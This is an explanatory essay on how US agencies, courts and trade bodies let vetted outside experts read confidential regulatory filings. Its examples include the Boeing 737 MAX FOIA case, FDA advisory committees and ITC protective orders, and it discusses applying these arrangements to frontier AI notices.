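# Controlled access for outside experts to confidential regulatory filings, and its use for frontier AI notices

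## Confidential filings and who may read them

A regulatory filing is a document that a company must or may submit to a government body. A drug maker sends its trial results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. An aircraft maker shows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how a new design meets the safety rules. Companies that plan a large merger give the competition authorities their sales figures and internal forecasts. Officials read the filing and make a decision, and everyone else usually sees only that decision and whatever summary the officials choose to publish.

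Companies have good commercial reasons to want their filings kept confidential, since a filing often contains what a rival would most like to have, such as a formula or a test method that took ten years to get right. If every filing became public, companies would also have a reason to tell regulators as little as possible. But secrecy removes the easiest check on the regulator. An academic chemist or a retired test pilot may know as much as the official who handled a filing, but without seeing it they cannot tell whether the official read it well.

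Agencies, courts and companies can let selected outsiders read confidential files without publishing them. An agency can appoint an outside expert (a specialist who doesn't work for the company and isn't a regular employee of the regulator) to a temporary government post with the same secrecy duties as its own staff. A court or agency can issue a protective order, which lets named people read confidential material for one case, with penalties for any other use. Companies can agree to use a clean team, a small group kept out of commercial decisions that reads a rival's sensitive data and passes on only approved conclusions. These arrangements developed in drug regulation, trade disputes, lawsuits and mergers. Since 2025, developers of the most capable AI models have also had to send regulators documents that the public cannot read, and the same arrangements might let competent independent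 experts read them.

### What US agencies may keep secret

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must hand them over unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4, the one that matters to companies, covers trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information supplied by someone outside the government. Regulators often use the term "confidential business information" for both categories.

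FDA rules define a trade secret narrowly, as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make or process goods, results from innovation or substantial effort, and is directly linked to production. Courts have accepted drug formulas and aircraft blueprints as trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, which federal agencies use. Courts did not accept a list of an airbag's features and performance, because it describes the finished product without revealing how to make it.

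Most disputes concern the second, much larger category. The FDA defines it as valuable business information of a type that the owner customarily holds in strict confidence. A safety analysis or a set of test results can qualify even if it reveals nothing about manufacture. The company can mark pages as exempt, and if the FDA is still inclined to release them, the company normally has ten working days to object. If the agency overrules the objection, it waits another five working days so that the company can go to court.

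After a 1974 ruling, courts generally treated information that a company had been required to file as confidential only if its release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get similar information later. The Supreme Court rejected that test in a case brought by the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper. The paper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating shop took in food stamps every year from 2005 to 2010. The trial judge accepted that rivals would gain something from the figures but did not think the harm would be substantial, and ordered their release. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) reversed that result. He relied on the ordinary meaning of "confidential" and found no mention of competitive harm in dictionaries from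 the 1960s. Information now qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. The dissenting justices would have required proof of some harm, which Gorsuch dismissed as a policy argument.

A company can now meet most of the test through its own conduct, because judges look at whether it restricts access internally, stamps its documents as confidential and makes people sign confidentiality agreements. The Department of Justice describes two remaining limits. First, a separate FOIA provision requires agencies to show that they foresee harm from release. The federal appeals court in New York reads this as harm to the company's commercial interests, while a federal judge in California held that the loss of privacy is harm enough. The second limit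 matters more to anyone designing a new filing system. Several courts have held that companies could not claim confidentiality when the agency had announced in advance that it would publish what it collected. A regulator therefore has the most freedom to set disclosure terms before it receives the first filing.

Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act (*Disclosure of confidential information generally* in the U.S. Code) prohibits disclosure. It makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose business information learned on the job "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". The information can concern trade secrets, processes, operations, "style of work", profits or losses. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The Act also applies to a few other groups, such as private-sector employees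 formally assigned to an agency.

An engineer at a university is in none of these groups. An official who showed her a confidential file without legal authority would risk prosecution, but she would have no duty under this statute to keep it secret. Any workable arrangement has to authorise the official to share the file and require the reader to keep it confidential.

Officials tend to assume that the Act's limits are clearer than they are. The federal appeals court in Washington long held that the Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency must withhold any information the exemption lets it withhold, unless another law or regulation authorises release. The Supreme Court widened the exemption in 2019, and courts have not settled whether the Act still covers everything in it. In *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023), the legal scholar Christopher Morten argues that most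 major regulators could lawfully disclose far more than they do.

### The 737 MAX files

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft and traced most of the causes to MCAS, flight-control software that Boeing had added because the plane's larger engines, mounted further forward, made a stall more likely in some manoeuvres. One false sensor reading could trigger the software several times, pushing the nose down each time. Boeing later admitted to prosecutors that it had deceived the FAA. It had told the agency that MCAS could switch on only in a rare high-speed turn, and an employee who discovered that it also did so at ordinary flying speeds did not tell the agency.

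So when Boeing rewrote the software and asked to put the plane back into service, people outside the FAA had reason to want to check the work. Flyers Rights, a passengers' organisation, filed a FOIA request dated October 31, 2019. It asked for the software changes Boeing had submitted, records analysing the flaws in MCAS and the proposed fixes, and any cost-benefit analysis of grounding the plane. The FAA found 49,000 pages. The group then narrowed its request to the records the agency would rely on in deciding whether to return the plane to service, which came to 9,443 pages.

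Flyers Rights got very little of the records it requested. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly (2021), in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. et al v. Federal Aviation Administration*, ordered the FAA to send the records to Boeing for comment, and Boeing objected to releasing information in 76 of them. The FAA's final index listed 108 documents. The agency released five in full and 22 with only employees' names blacked out. It blacked out commercial material in 38 more and withheld 37 entirely. (The judge's figures account for 102 of the 108.) In the last batch, the FAA blacked out nearly everything except cover memos and transmittal letters.

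Six aviation specialists gave sworn statements for Flyers Rights, each saying it was "impossible" to express any view on whether the plane was safe without the withheld material. Judge Kollar-Kotelly did not dispute this, but she ruled for the FAA, writing that the importance of the records to outside scrutiny "has no bearing on whether such material must be disclosed under FOIA".

The appeal failed as well. Judge David Tatel (2023), writing for a unanimous court in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration*, rejected the group's arguments. Flyers Rights pointed out that the FAA's head had promised Congress transparency and that Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Tatel replied that general promises do not amount to an explicit undertaking to release particular documents. The group also argued that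 Boeing's methods for proving compliance had in effect become secret law, and he answered that methods one company devised for one aircraft bind nobody else. Finally, the group asked the FAA to separate the harmless passages from the sensitive ones, but Boeing had sworn that even the tables of contents would show rivals how it obtains certification, and the court found the agency's explanation detailed enough.

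Four of the documents also contained the FAA's comments on Boeing's submissions, and Flyers Rights argued that the government could not have "obtained" its own comments from Boeing. The court allowed the FAA to withhold the comments to the extent that they would reveal what Boeing had supplied, and two of the documents remained fully withheld. This may be the worst part of the ruling for an outside reviewer, because the regulator's questions to the company are the best evidence of how closely it examined the submissions, and they can be withheld along with the company's answers.

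The result is hard to fault as a reading of the statute. Under FOIA, if an agency must release a record to one requester, it must in principle release it to anyone, including Airbus. Neither court could use the Act to let six engineers read the 9,443 pages under a promise of confidentiality. The courts could only order the pages released to anyone who asked or let the agency withhold them.

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* gives the public a summary of the agency's review, the order that returned the plane to service in November 2020, and the final report of a Technical Advisory Board, a panel of specialists that gave the fix a second review. But the panel's members came from inside government, and outsiders cannot check its report against the confidential documents. In a later appeal to the FAA over a different Boeing document, FlyersRights complained that independent experts still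 had no clear evidence that the aircraft was fixed. This campaign group's complaint doesn't show that the fix was bad, but outsiders had no way to establish whether it worked.

### Frontier AI notices

A frontier AI notice is a filing in which a developer tells a regulator about a highly capable AI model, its risks or its safeguards. Few kinds exist so far. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations of training computation, the level at which the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and companies that signed the accompanying code of practice send the Office their safety framework and a report on each such model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical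 safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the law exempts both kinds of filing from the state's public records act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Both states also require large developers to publish a safety framework. FOIA binds only US federal agencies, so the EU, California and New York each apply their own secrecy rules, but an independent researcher who wants to check a confidential notice is in roughly the same position as the six aviation specialists.

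### What to ask of any arrangement

Letting an outsider in can mean a great deal or almost nothing, and three questions help to tell which.

An outside expert could be given a summary, the filing itself or the company's raw test data, and the filing alone may not be enough. Boeing had misled the FAA about when the 737 MAX's MCAS software could switch on, so an engineer who read the original filing would have seen the same false account as the officials. She might still have noticed that the software relied on a single sensor, but to discover that the account was false she would have needed test records or the right to question Boeing's staff.

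How well the arrangement protects confidential information depends on who owes a duty of secrecy, what happens to someone who breaks it, and how often people have broken it. Information can also spread without a deliberate leak. Experts who know a field well enough to judge a filing have often worked for one of the company's competitors, or may do so next year, and they cannot forget a clever test method when they change jobs.

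Access rules must settle what the expert may say and to whom. An engineer who reads everything but may speak only to the FAA can improve the agency's decision. To help passengers who have stopped trusting the FAA, she must at least be allowed to tell the public whether she agreed with the agency and whether anyone withheld documents from her. Companies understandably resist such public statements, because even a bare "I disagree" leads people to ask why, and an honest answer may require revealing confidential material.

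## The rules on appointing outside experts as temporary government employees

US agencies can let an outside specialist read a confidential filing by giving her a government job, which can be unpaid and part-time. Officials can then share the file with her as a colleague, and the Trade Secrets Act applies to her as it does to any permanent employee. The FDA has done this since the 1970s, and its rules cover most of the details.

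### From outsider to adviser

If the FDA wants to consult a university chemist about a new drug, it can't simply let her read the file as a private citizen. Under *Public Information* (2016) in the Code of Federal Regulations, once the FDA properly shows a record to one member of the public, everyone else can have it too. The rule makes an exception for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the FDA may disclose that material only to those whom the secrecy protects, which in practice means the company and not the chemist.

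So the FDA appoints her as a special government employee. *Definitions* in the U.S. Code defines this as someone whom an agency takes on, with or without pay, for temporary duties lasting no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. She can serve the days consecutively or spread them over the year, and she can keep her university post. Congress created the category in 1962, with lighter ethics rules than those for career staff, who generally may not represent outside parties in dealings with the government. Under *Activities of Officers and Employees* in the U.S. Code, the chemist may not represent outside parties in any case she worked on as an adviser. For other cases pending at the FDA, the ban applies only if she has served there for more than 60 days in the past year.

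Before each meeting about a particular product, an FDA advisory committee member sends the agency a confidential report of any related financial interests. FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) explains that the agency checks her interests and those of her family, her business partners, her employer and any company with which she is discussing a job. If her university owns a patent on a rival drug, she has a conflict even if she had nothing to do with the patent.

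*Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) in the U.S. Code makes it a crime for her to advise on a matter in which she knows she has any of these interests, unless an exemption applies or the official responsible for her appointment waives the conflict. If she serves on an advisory committee, that official must certify in writing that the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The FDA must then publish the type and size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver, normally at least 15 days before the meeting. The FDA's form gives the amounts in ranges, such as $10,001 to $25,000. The agency can also limit a waiver, for instance by letting her speak but not vote. In 2012, Congress repealed a stricter test, under which the FDA could grant a waiver only if the committee needed the member's "essential expertise".

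These checks are better at detecting financial conflicts than at detecting risks from what an expert knows. A chemist who left a rival company some years ago and sold her shares has no financial interest to report, but she still knows what her old colleagues would like to find out. The FDA does screen separately for relationships that could make a member look partial. After she stops advising, the Code of Federal Regulations permanently bars her from representing anyone but the government in a case she worked on, but it doesn't stop her from taking a laboratory job with the applicant's competitor. The applicant would then have to rely on her duty of secrecy.

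Once the chemist has her appointment and has passed these checks, the FDA can let her read the file under 21 CFR 20.84. This rule, *Disclosure to consultants, advisory committees, State and local government officials* in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the FDA to share protected data with its consultants, its committees and anyone else it has appointed in this way, but "for use only in their work" with the agency. They are then under the same disclosure restrictions as any other FDA employee. The FDA does not need the company's consent. But the rule provides only that the FDA "may" share the data, so an appointed expert has no right to see a document that officials prefer to withhold.

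### One manufacturing document in an FDA committee

Suppose a company applies to sell a protein drug made in living cells. FDA reviewers worry that the purification step leaves an impurity that could cause allergic reactions. The company's description of that step is a trade secret. The agency takes the question to an advisory committee, a standing group of outside experts, most of whom are special government employees.

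The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires advisory committees to meet in public and gives the public access to the papers they receive. But the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions also apply to those papers, so the FDA can give committee members a page about purification and withhold it from everyone else.

FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) sets out a timetable in working days. The agency tells the company about the meeting 55 days ahead. If the company wants to include secrets in its briefing paper, it sends a complete version and a redacted one 42 days ahead, and explains each redaction in detail. If the FDA disagrees, the two sides have until 28 days before the meeting to settle what the public will see. A company that still objects can go to court, and the agency may postpone the meeting until the judge rules.

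Committee members receive the complete papers between 21 and 14 working days before the meeting. The FDA also sends them its briefing paper and tells them in writing which passages they may not discuss in open session. The public version goes online at least two full working days before the meeting. In the example, it would have a gap in place of the purification step, perhaps with a note giving the number of paragraphs or pages removed.

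If the members need to discuss the impurity in detail, the FDA has to close part of the meeting. Under 21 CFR 14.27, *Determination to close portions of advisory committee meetings*, it can't close the whole meeting. The Designated Federal Officer, who runs the committee's administration, writes a request that names the subject and gives the reasons for secrecy. The FDA Commissioner decides with the agreement of the agency's chief lawyer. The closed part must be as short as possible, and the FDA has to announce its reasons in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette.

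The rule also lists topics that the FDA ordinarily may not discuss in a closed session, including information about a drug that is already public and general methods for testing a class of drugs. The committee must normally discuss its recommendations in public too, unless the subject itself justifies secrecy or the members cannot separate that discussion from the confidential material. In the example, they might spend an hour in private on the purification records, then debate in public whether the drug is safe enough.

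During that private hour, the voting members stay in the room with the federal officer, a transcriber, consultants and any FDA staff the chair invites. The company's presenters may attend to explain their process, along with a reasonable number of colleagues. Non-voting members who represent consumers may also stay if they are special government employees. Non-voting members who represent industry, who may well work for the applicant's rivals, are not among those listed as allowed to stay. When the FDA instead closes a session to protect its own draft documents, all committee members may attend, including those from industry, but outside consultants must leave.

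The FDA has good reason to be strict about who attends a closed session. If the officer and the chair knowingly admit one person who isn't on the list, the session becomes open to anyone. Someone who gets in without permission has to leave, and their presence doesn't entitle anyone else to attend or to see the transcript.

Afterwards, an outsider can read the edited briefing papers, the published reason for closing part of the meeting, any conflict waivers and the record of the open session, including the members' advice, but not the purification records or the confidential parts of the closed transcript. A member worried by the purification records may tell the public that she is not satisfied with the drug's purity, but she may not disclose the figure that worried her.

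### Open meetings without secrets

Many FDA committee members never read confidential material, because most committee meetings are open to the public and companies have an incentive to keep such material out of their briefing papers. The FDA strongly encourages companies to write papers that it can publish in full. A company that does so can submit its paper 22 working days before the meeting instead of 42, which gives it four more weeks to prepare. Committee members then receive the same company paper as the public.

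These papers can still be useful. The FDA normally treats summaries of safety and effectiveness data, trial protocols and statistical analyses as publishable once a product reaches a committee. It normally treats complete sets of raw data, product failure rates and manufacturing details as exempt from disclosure, so a paper that it can publish whole will usually omit them. The FDA's own reviewers can examine an applicant's data in far more depth than committee members, who depend heavily on what those reviewers put in the paper. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to check the regulator. The six specialists in the 737 MAX case wanted the records on which the FAA would base its decision, and an advisory committee of this kind might have received only a summary.

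The 2008 guidance also relies on the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court rejected in *Argus Leader*. A company that wants to withhold a safety summary today might argue that it need only show that it keeps such summaries private. That argument would be awkward for a drug maker that planned to present the same results at an open meeting, and under the guidance, companies will find it hard to claim secrecy for information they intend to discuss in public. The guidance's openness probably depends more on the custom of debating new drugs in public than on the old legal test.

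### The nuclear regulator's committee

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors, and the Atomic Energy Act requires its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review applications to build and operate nuclear power plants. The FDA's Commissioner, by contrast, can often choose whether to consult a committee. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the NRC's committee is independent of the agency's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members. Most of its meetings are open to the public.

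The committee can meet in private and still give its opinion publicly. In July 2026 it sent the NRC's chairman a letter about a plan to rewrite the licensing rules. That letter, ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), mentions several closed subcommittee sessions as well as the full committee's meeting. The NRC published the letter and a transcript of the full committee's meeting. A signed letter from people who attended the closed sessions is more useful to an outsider than a vote, because it can give reasons.

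President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum that the law requires and to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". It also calls for a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months. The president could not abolish duties that Congress had written into the Act, but the NRC could remove the many others it had added through its own regulations.

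One such regulation, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* in the Code of Federal Regulations, still required every application to renew a reactor's licence to go to the committee as of June 2026. On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule that deletes this regulation (Gayed 2026, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*). The rule also ends the committee's power to start general safety studies on its own initiative and to make the NRC answer its recommendations within 90 days. It takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives serious objections by December 17 and has to withdraw it.

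Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the change, argues that the committee had become a second regulator that repeated the work of the NRC's own engineers. An independent check is meant to repeat some work, though this does take time and money. According to figures he takes from the rule, the saving is 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel for each of 85 expected renewals, or about 7,400 hours and $2 million in all, which is little for an industry of that size. Ending the committee's reviews every three years of the NRC's safety research would save far more, about 73,100 hours.

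The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the rule in the agency's press release, reproduced in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). His support carries some weight, although the commissioners who wrote the rule also appoint the committee. *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (Patteson, 2026) reported that Democrats objected in July 2026 to a bill that would limit the committee's reviews of new reactors. In a letter that September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the effect of all its reforms on independent oversight, and asked what part the safeguards committee had played in those reforms.

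### How much independence appointment allows

Officials control much of what appointed experts can do. They choose the members and draft the questions, and at the FDA they also decide which parts of the file go into the agency's briefing paper. An expert who suspects a problem in a document she hasn't seen can ask for it, but she can't require officials to provide it. The FDA, like most agencies with advisory committees, makes the final decision itself.

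Officials can also remove the experts. On June 9, 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on who should receive which vaccines. He said the public had lost trust in the committee because of conflicts of interest, and he named eight replacements two days later. The dismissed members had already gone through disclosure and conflict checks like the FDA's. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced, but it doesn't guarantee members a full term. An expert who wants to keep reading confidential files therefore has some reason to avoid antagonising the officials who appointed her.

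Appointed experts also cannot publish what they read. If the chemist concludes that the FDA misjudged the impurity, she can tell the agency so in as much detail as she likes, but she may not take the data to a journal, even if the agency ignores her. The duty of secrecy still applies after she resigns.

Still, a committee's public role gives its members some power that a private adviser lacks. The open session produces a transcript and often a vote with names attached, and an agency that goes against the vote has to explain why. In November 2020 an FDA committee considered Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and none of its 11 voting members accepted the company's one positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved it the following June on other grounds, and three members resigned in protest. Doctors and insurers could read the members' reasons and judge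 for themselves. The dismissed vaccine advisers were also able to respond publicly. Within days, all 17 signed an article in the medical journal *JAMA* that criticised Kennedy's decision.

In both disputes, though, the experts argued largely from public evidence, and secrecy would have made their position much weaker. A lopsided vote after a closed session warns the public that something is wrong, but the agency can reply that critics haven't seen the data, and the members who have seen it are not allowed to answer in detail.

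The FDA can also take confidential advice without a public record of a vote. Under *Scope* in the Code of Federal Regulations, two or more consultants who meet the agency on an ad hoc basis are not an advisory committee, and neither is an internal FDA group that includes one or two special government employees, so the rules on open meetings don't apply to them. The chemist could advise the FDA this way, reading the entire purification file and questioning staff about it for weeks, and the public might never learn that she had disagreed with them.

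## The rules on protective orders in court cases and agency proceedings

Officials choose the university chemist in the FDA example and decide what she can read. A protective order can give access to people whom officials would not have chosen, including experts working for the regulator's opponents. These readers remain private citizens, so their duty of secrecy comes from the order and generally not from the Trade Secrets Act.

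### How a court order works

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company accused of selling a dangerous product may have to hand over design files, test results and internal emails. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge restrict what recipients do with the documents if there is "good cause", and it mentions trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan 2012), a guide published by the federal courts' research agency, explains that the company must show that disclosure would cause a specific and serious injury, and that general predictions of harm are not enough.

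Judges can't check every page of a large case in advance, so courts often issue a blanket protective order. The company marks documents as confidential, and the other side must treat them that way. If the other side objects, the company has to justify the label. Reagan notes that parties are often more willing to hand over documents on these terms. But plaintiffs' lawyers complain, in a magazine of their trade group, the American Association for Justice, that companies mark nearly everything and leave opponents little practical chance of challenging the labels.

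The *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information* is a template from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley. Documents marked "confidential" can go to the opposing company's staff who need them for the case. Those marked "attorneys' eyes only" can go to its outside lawyers and approved experts, but not to its ordinary employees. Parties can add a stricter level for source code.

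Suppose a software company accuses a competitor of copying its product and hires an engineer to compare the two programs. The template excludes her if she has ever worked for either company or one of their competitors, or is expected to. In a field with a few leading companies, that would rule out many of the people who understand the product best, although the parties can agree on a looser definition.

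Before an outside expert sees anything above the lowest level of secrecy, the company that hired her must send the competitor that owns the documents her name, résumé and employer. It must also list everyone who has paid her for work in her field over the past five years and every case in which she has testified. The competitor has 14 days to object in detail. If the two sides can't resolve an objection by talking, the company that hired her asks the judge to approve her, but the competitor must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for her to see the documents.

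The engineer then signs an undertaking, under penalty of perjury, not to disclose the material. She also accepts the court's authority over her, even after the case ends. If she breaks the order, the judge can hold her in contempt, which can mean a fine or jail.

To read the source code, she goes to an office of the competitor's lawyers or another agreed place. The code is on a secured computer in a secured room, with no connection to the internet or any other machine, and she may not copy it onto a device. The competitor's representatives may watch her, but only to make sure she isn't recording or copying anything. She can ask for printouts of short passages she needs for her report, and her side must lock them away and keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

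Within 60 days of the end of the case, including any appeals, each side must return or destroy the other's documents and certify that it has done so. Lawyers may keep an archive of court papers and expert reports, but the duty of secrecy continues indefinitely.

The template also partly addresses the risk, left open by the FDA's rules, that an expert will use what she has learned in her next job. An optional clause bars anyone who reads the most sensitive material from helping to write patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends. A footnote suggests that the parties may also want to limit an expert's other work while the case continues. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Protecting Trade Secrets in Litigation About Them* (2021), a draft by a group that includes trade-secret lawyers, warns that a nondisclosure agreement may not be enough if the expert is, or may become,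 a competitor of the company whose secrets she reads.

### Why a court may restrict speech

An order that bars someone from discussing what she has read looks like censorship, which the First Amendment normally forbids. The Supreme Court considered this problem in a case involving Keith Rhinehart, a spiritual medium who led the Aquarian Foundation, a religious group with fewer than 1,000 members, most of them in Washington State. After two local newspapers published 11 articles about him, including reports that he had sold magical stones "expelled" from his body, he and several followers sued for defamation and invasion of privacy, asking for $14.1 million.

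The newspapers demanded the names of the foundation's donors and members, and said they intended to use what they learned in future articles. Members gave sworn statements about threats and attacks. The trial judge ordered the foundation to identify everyone who had donated over a five-year period, but barred the newspapers from publishing the information or using it outside the case.

In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order barring newspapers from publishing names they had obtained through a lawsuit. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that the newspapers had the names only because court procedures forced the foundation to hand them over. They had no constitutional right to information "made available only for purposes of trying his suit", and they could still publish the same facts if they learned them some other way. The state also had a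 good reason for the restriction, since people might not bring valid claims if a lawsuit meant exposing their private affairs.

The decision covers discovery before trial. The Supreme Court of Washington, which had ruled on the case earlier, saw merit in a broader argument that when the government requires someone to provide information, those who receive it give up the right to use it except as the agency permits. That argument would also apply to regulatory filings. Powell didn't adopt it, but his own reasoning supports a similar conclusion. An expert who agrees to secrecy in exchange for a confidential filing gives up little that she could have said before. A law that barred her from discussing what she already knew would be much harder to defend.

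Court secrecy also weakens as a case proceeds. Reagan notes a strong presumption that the public can see evidence admitted at trial or relied on by a judge to decide the merits. The engineer's findings may therefore become public in open court unless the judge seals that evidence.

### Protective orders in trade cases

Agencies can issue protective orders themselves, and US trade cases have the most developed system. Suppose an American pipe maker complains that Korean producers are selling pipe in the United States at unfairly low prices. The Commerce Department decides whether the prices are unfair, and the US International Trade Commission decides whether the imports harm the American industry. The Commission collects confidential figures on profits, investment and production. The Korean producers need the American company's figures to answer the claim of harm, but the company does not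 want competitors to see them.

Congress made access mandatory in trade cases. Under the trade statute, reproduced in the United States Code Annotated's *Access to information* (2024), both agencies "shall make" confidential business information available to the parties under a protective order, while the FDA's rule uses only "may". A party that is refused access can go to court. If Commerce decides to release a company's figures and the company refuses, Commerce must return the figures and ignore them. So a company that wants Commerce to rely on its numbers has to accept that experts for the other side will check them.

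The agencies don't have to share privileged or classified material, or specific information, such as a trade secret, for which there is "a clear and compelling need to withhold". Commerce can't release customer names until late in the case. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a company can ask the Trade Commission's Secretary, who administers the orders, to exempt a particular document. If the Secretary refuses, the company gets the document back and can file its submission without it. A drug's formula might well qualify for an exemption, but sales figures, which make up most of the information needed in a trade dispute, usually would not.

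#### Who may apply

A lawyer for a party to the case can apply for access, and so can an expert working under that lawyer's direction. An expert who regularly appears before the Trade Commission can apply without a supervising lawyer if she represents a party. If a party has no lawyer, another representative can apply. The eligible parties include American producers, importers, foreign producers and their governments, and unions. A builder who buys pipe from an importer can't get access, and neither can a consumer group, although the agencies must let them submit information.

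The rules also exclude anyone involved in a party's "competitive decisionmaking", such as setting prices or designing products. The Korean producer's sales manager would find it hard to ignore the American company's costs the next time he set a price. This keeps out most company employees who would want to read the file, but working for the company doesn't disqualify someone by itself. In the *Matsushita* case (1991), a federal appeals court held that the Trade Commission could not refuse an in-house lawyer merely because he was also a corporate officer. In-house lawyers must describe their duties, disclose their financial holdings in the company and say whether they help to set its prices.

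Each person applies for access individually, and an approved economist may not discuss the figures with a colleague who hasn't been approved. Approved readers must lock the material away when they aren't using it, report any breach promptly, and return or destroy their copies when the Secretary requires it. They may use the figures only in that investigation and any court review of it.

#### Access within 45 days

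After the American company files its complaint, the Trade Commission ordinarily has 45 days to decide whether there is a reasonable indication of harm. If it finds none, the case ends. Congress intended outside experts to have the confidential figures during this preliminary phase.

The U.S. International Trade Commission's *An Introduction to Administrative Protective Order Practice in Import Injury Investigations* (2022), a handbook for lawyers, gives the main deadlines. The Korean producers' lawyer must normally apply within seven days of the official notice that the investigation has begun. The Secretary typically answers within three business days, and the American company then has two days to send its complete complaint, including the confidential figures. A lawyer who applies on the last day can therefore see those figures about two weeks after the notice. If a company objects to the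 release of particular information, the Secretary must decide within ten days of receiving the information, instead of the usual seven. Once the Secretary has approved the readers, the parties must send later confidential submissions directly to those readers when they file them.

An outside economist may have only a week or so with the confidential data, because Trade Commission staff usually hold a conference about three weeks after the complaint arrives and take written arguments a few days later.

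This shows that an agency can clear outsiders and give them confidential files within a short statutory deadline, but the speed depends on particular conditions. The Secretary issues one standard order at the start of each case, and applicants may not change its wording, so nobody has to negotiate terms. Applicants swear that they meet the requirements, which takes much less time than a financial check like the FDA's. Many are specialists whom the Trade Commission already knows. An agency clearing a professor for the first time, for a kind of filing that nobody has reviewed before, would probably take longer.

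The public sees only some of the expert's work. She puts the confidential figures in brackets in her side's submission, and her side also files a version without them. The trade statute requires a company that claims secrecy to provide a public summary that allows "a reasonable understanding" of the substance, or to explain why it can't. A member of the public can often follow the argument about whether imports harmed the industry but can't check the arithmetic.

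#### Sanctions

The Trade Commission can bar an offender from appearing before it for up to seven years, along with the offender's partners, associates, employer and employees. An economist who emails a confidential table to the wrong person can therefore put her whole firm's trade practice at risk. The Commission can also refer the case to federal prosecutors or a professional ethics body, issue a public or private reprimand, and strike the offender's submissions from the record. In the parallel system for panel appeals under North American trade agreements, offenders also face a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

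The range of penalties is wide because the U.S. International Trade Commission deals with careless lawyers as well as deliberate leakers. Common breaches include leaving confidential figures in the public version of a document and failing to return or destroy material on time, according to its *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* for fiscal year 2023. The Trade Commission treats offenders more leniently if the breach was unintentional and they reported it promptly, and more severely if an unauthorised person read the information. It publishes annual summaries, but the records of its breach investigations are exempt from FOIA requests, so outsiders cannot check whether its penalties were appropriate.

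These penalties most strongly deter people who earn their living from trade cases. The handbook says the Trade Commission requires lawyers to belong to a US bar because it wants to admit only people it can effectively punish. A seven-year ban would ruin a trade lawyer, but an academic who worked on a single case might barely notice it, so the threat to her would have to come from prosecutors, her university or the lawyer supervising her.

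The Trade Commission also hears complaints about unfair imports under section 337 of the Tariff Act, many involving patents. These cases may be a better model for technical filings, because the confidential material can include product designs and the readers include technical experts. An administrative law judge writes the protective order for each case, and a company that supplies confidential material can object to a proposed expert, much as it could in the California court.

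### Nuclear licensing

In most trade cases the parties are on opposite sides of a market. The NRC's procedure is closer to what an outside critic of a safety filing would need, because it also serves people who live near a nuclear plant and may want to oppose its licence. The NRC grants them a hearing only if they raise a specific, supported objection to the application, so if the relevant pages are confidential, they need to read them first.

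When an application contains confidential material of this kind, the NRC publishes a standard order along with the notice that invites requests for a hearing. Anyone who expects to ask for a hearing has ten days to request the confidential documents. They must explain how the licence could harm them and why they can't write an objection using only the public version. NRC staff then have ten days to decide whether the person has a legitimate need for the documents and is likely to have standing, meaning a personal stake that entitles someone to bring a case. For a new reactor, the NRC generally presumes that people living within 50 miles have standing.

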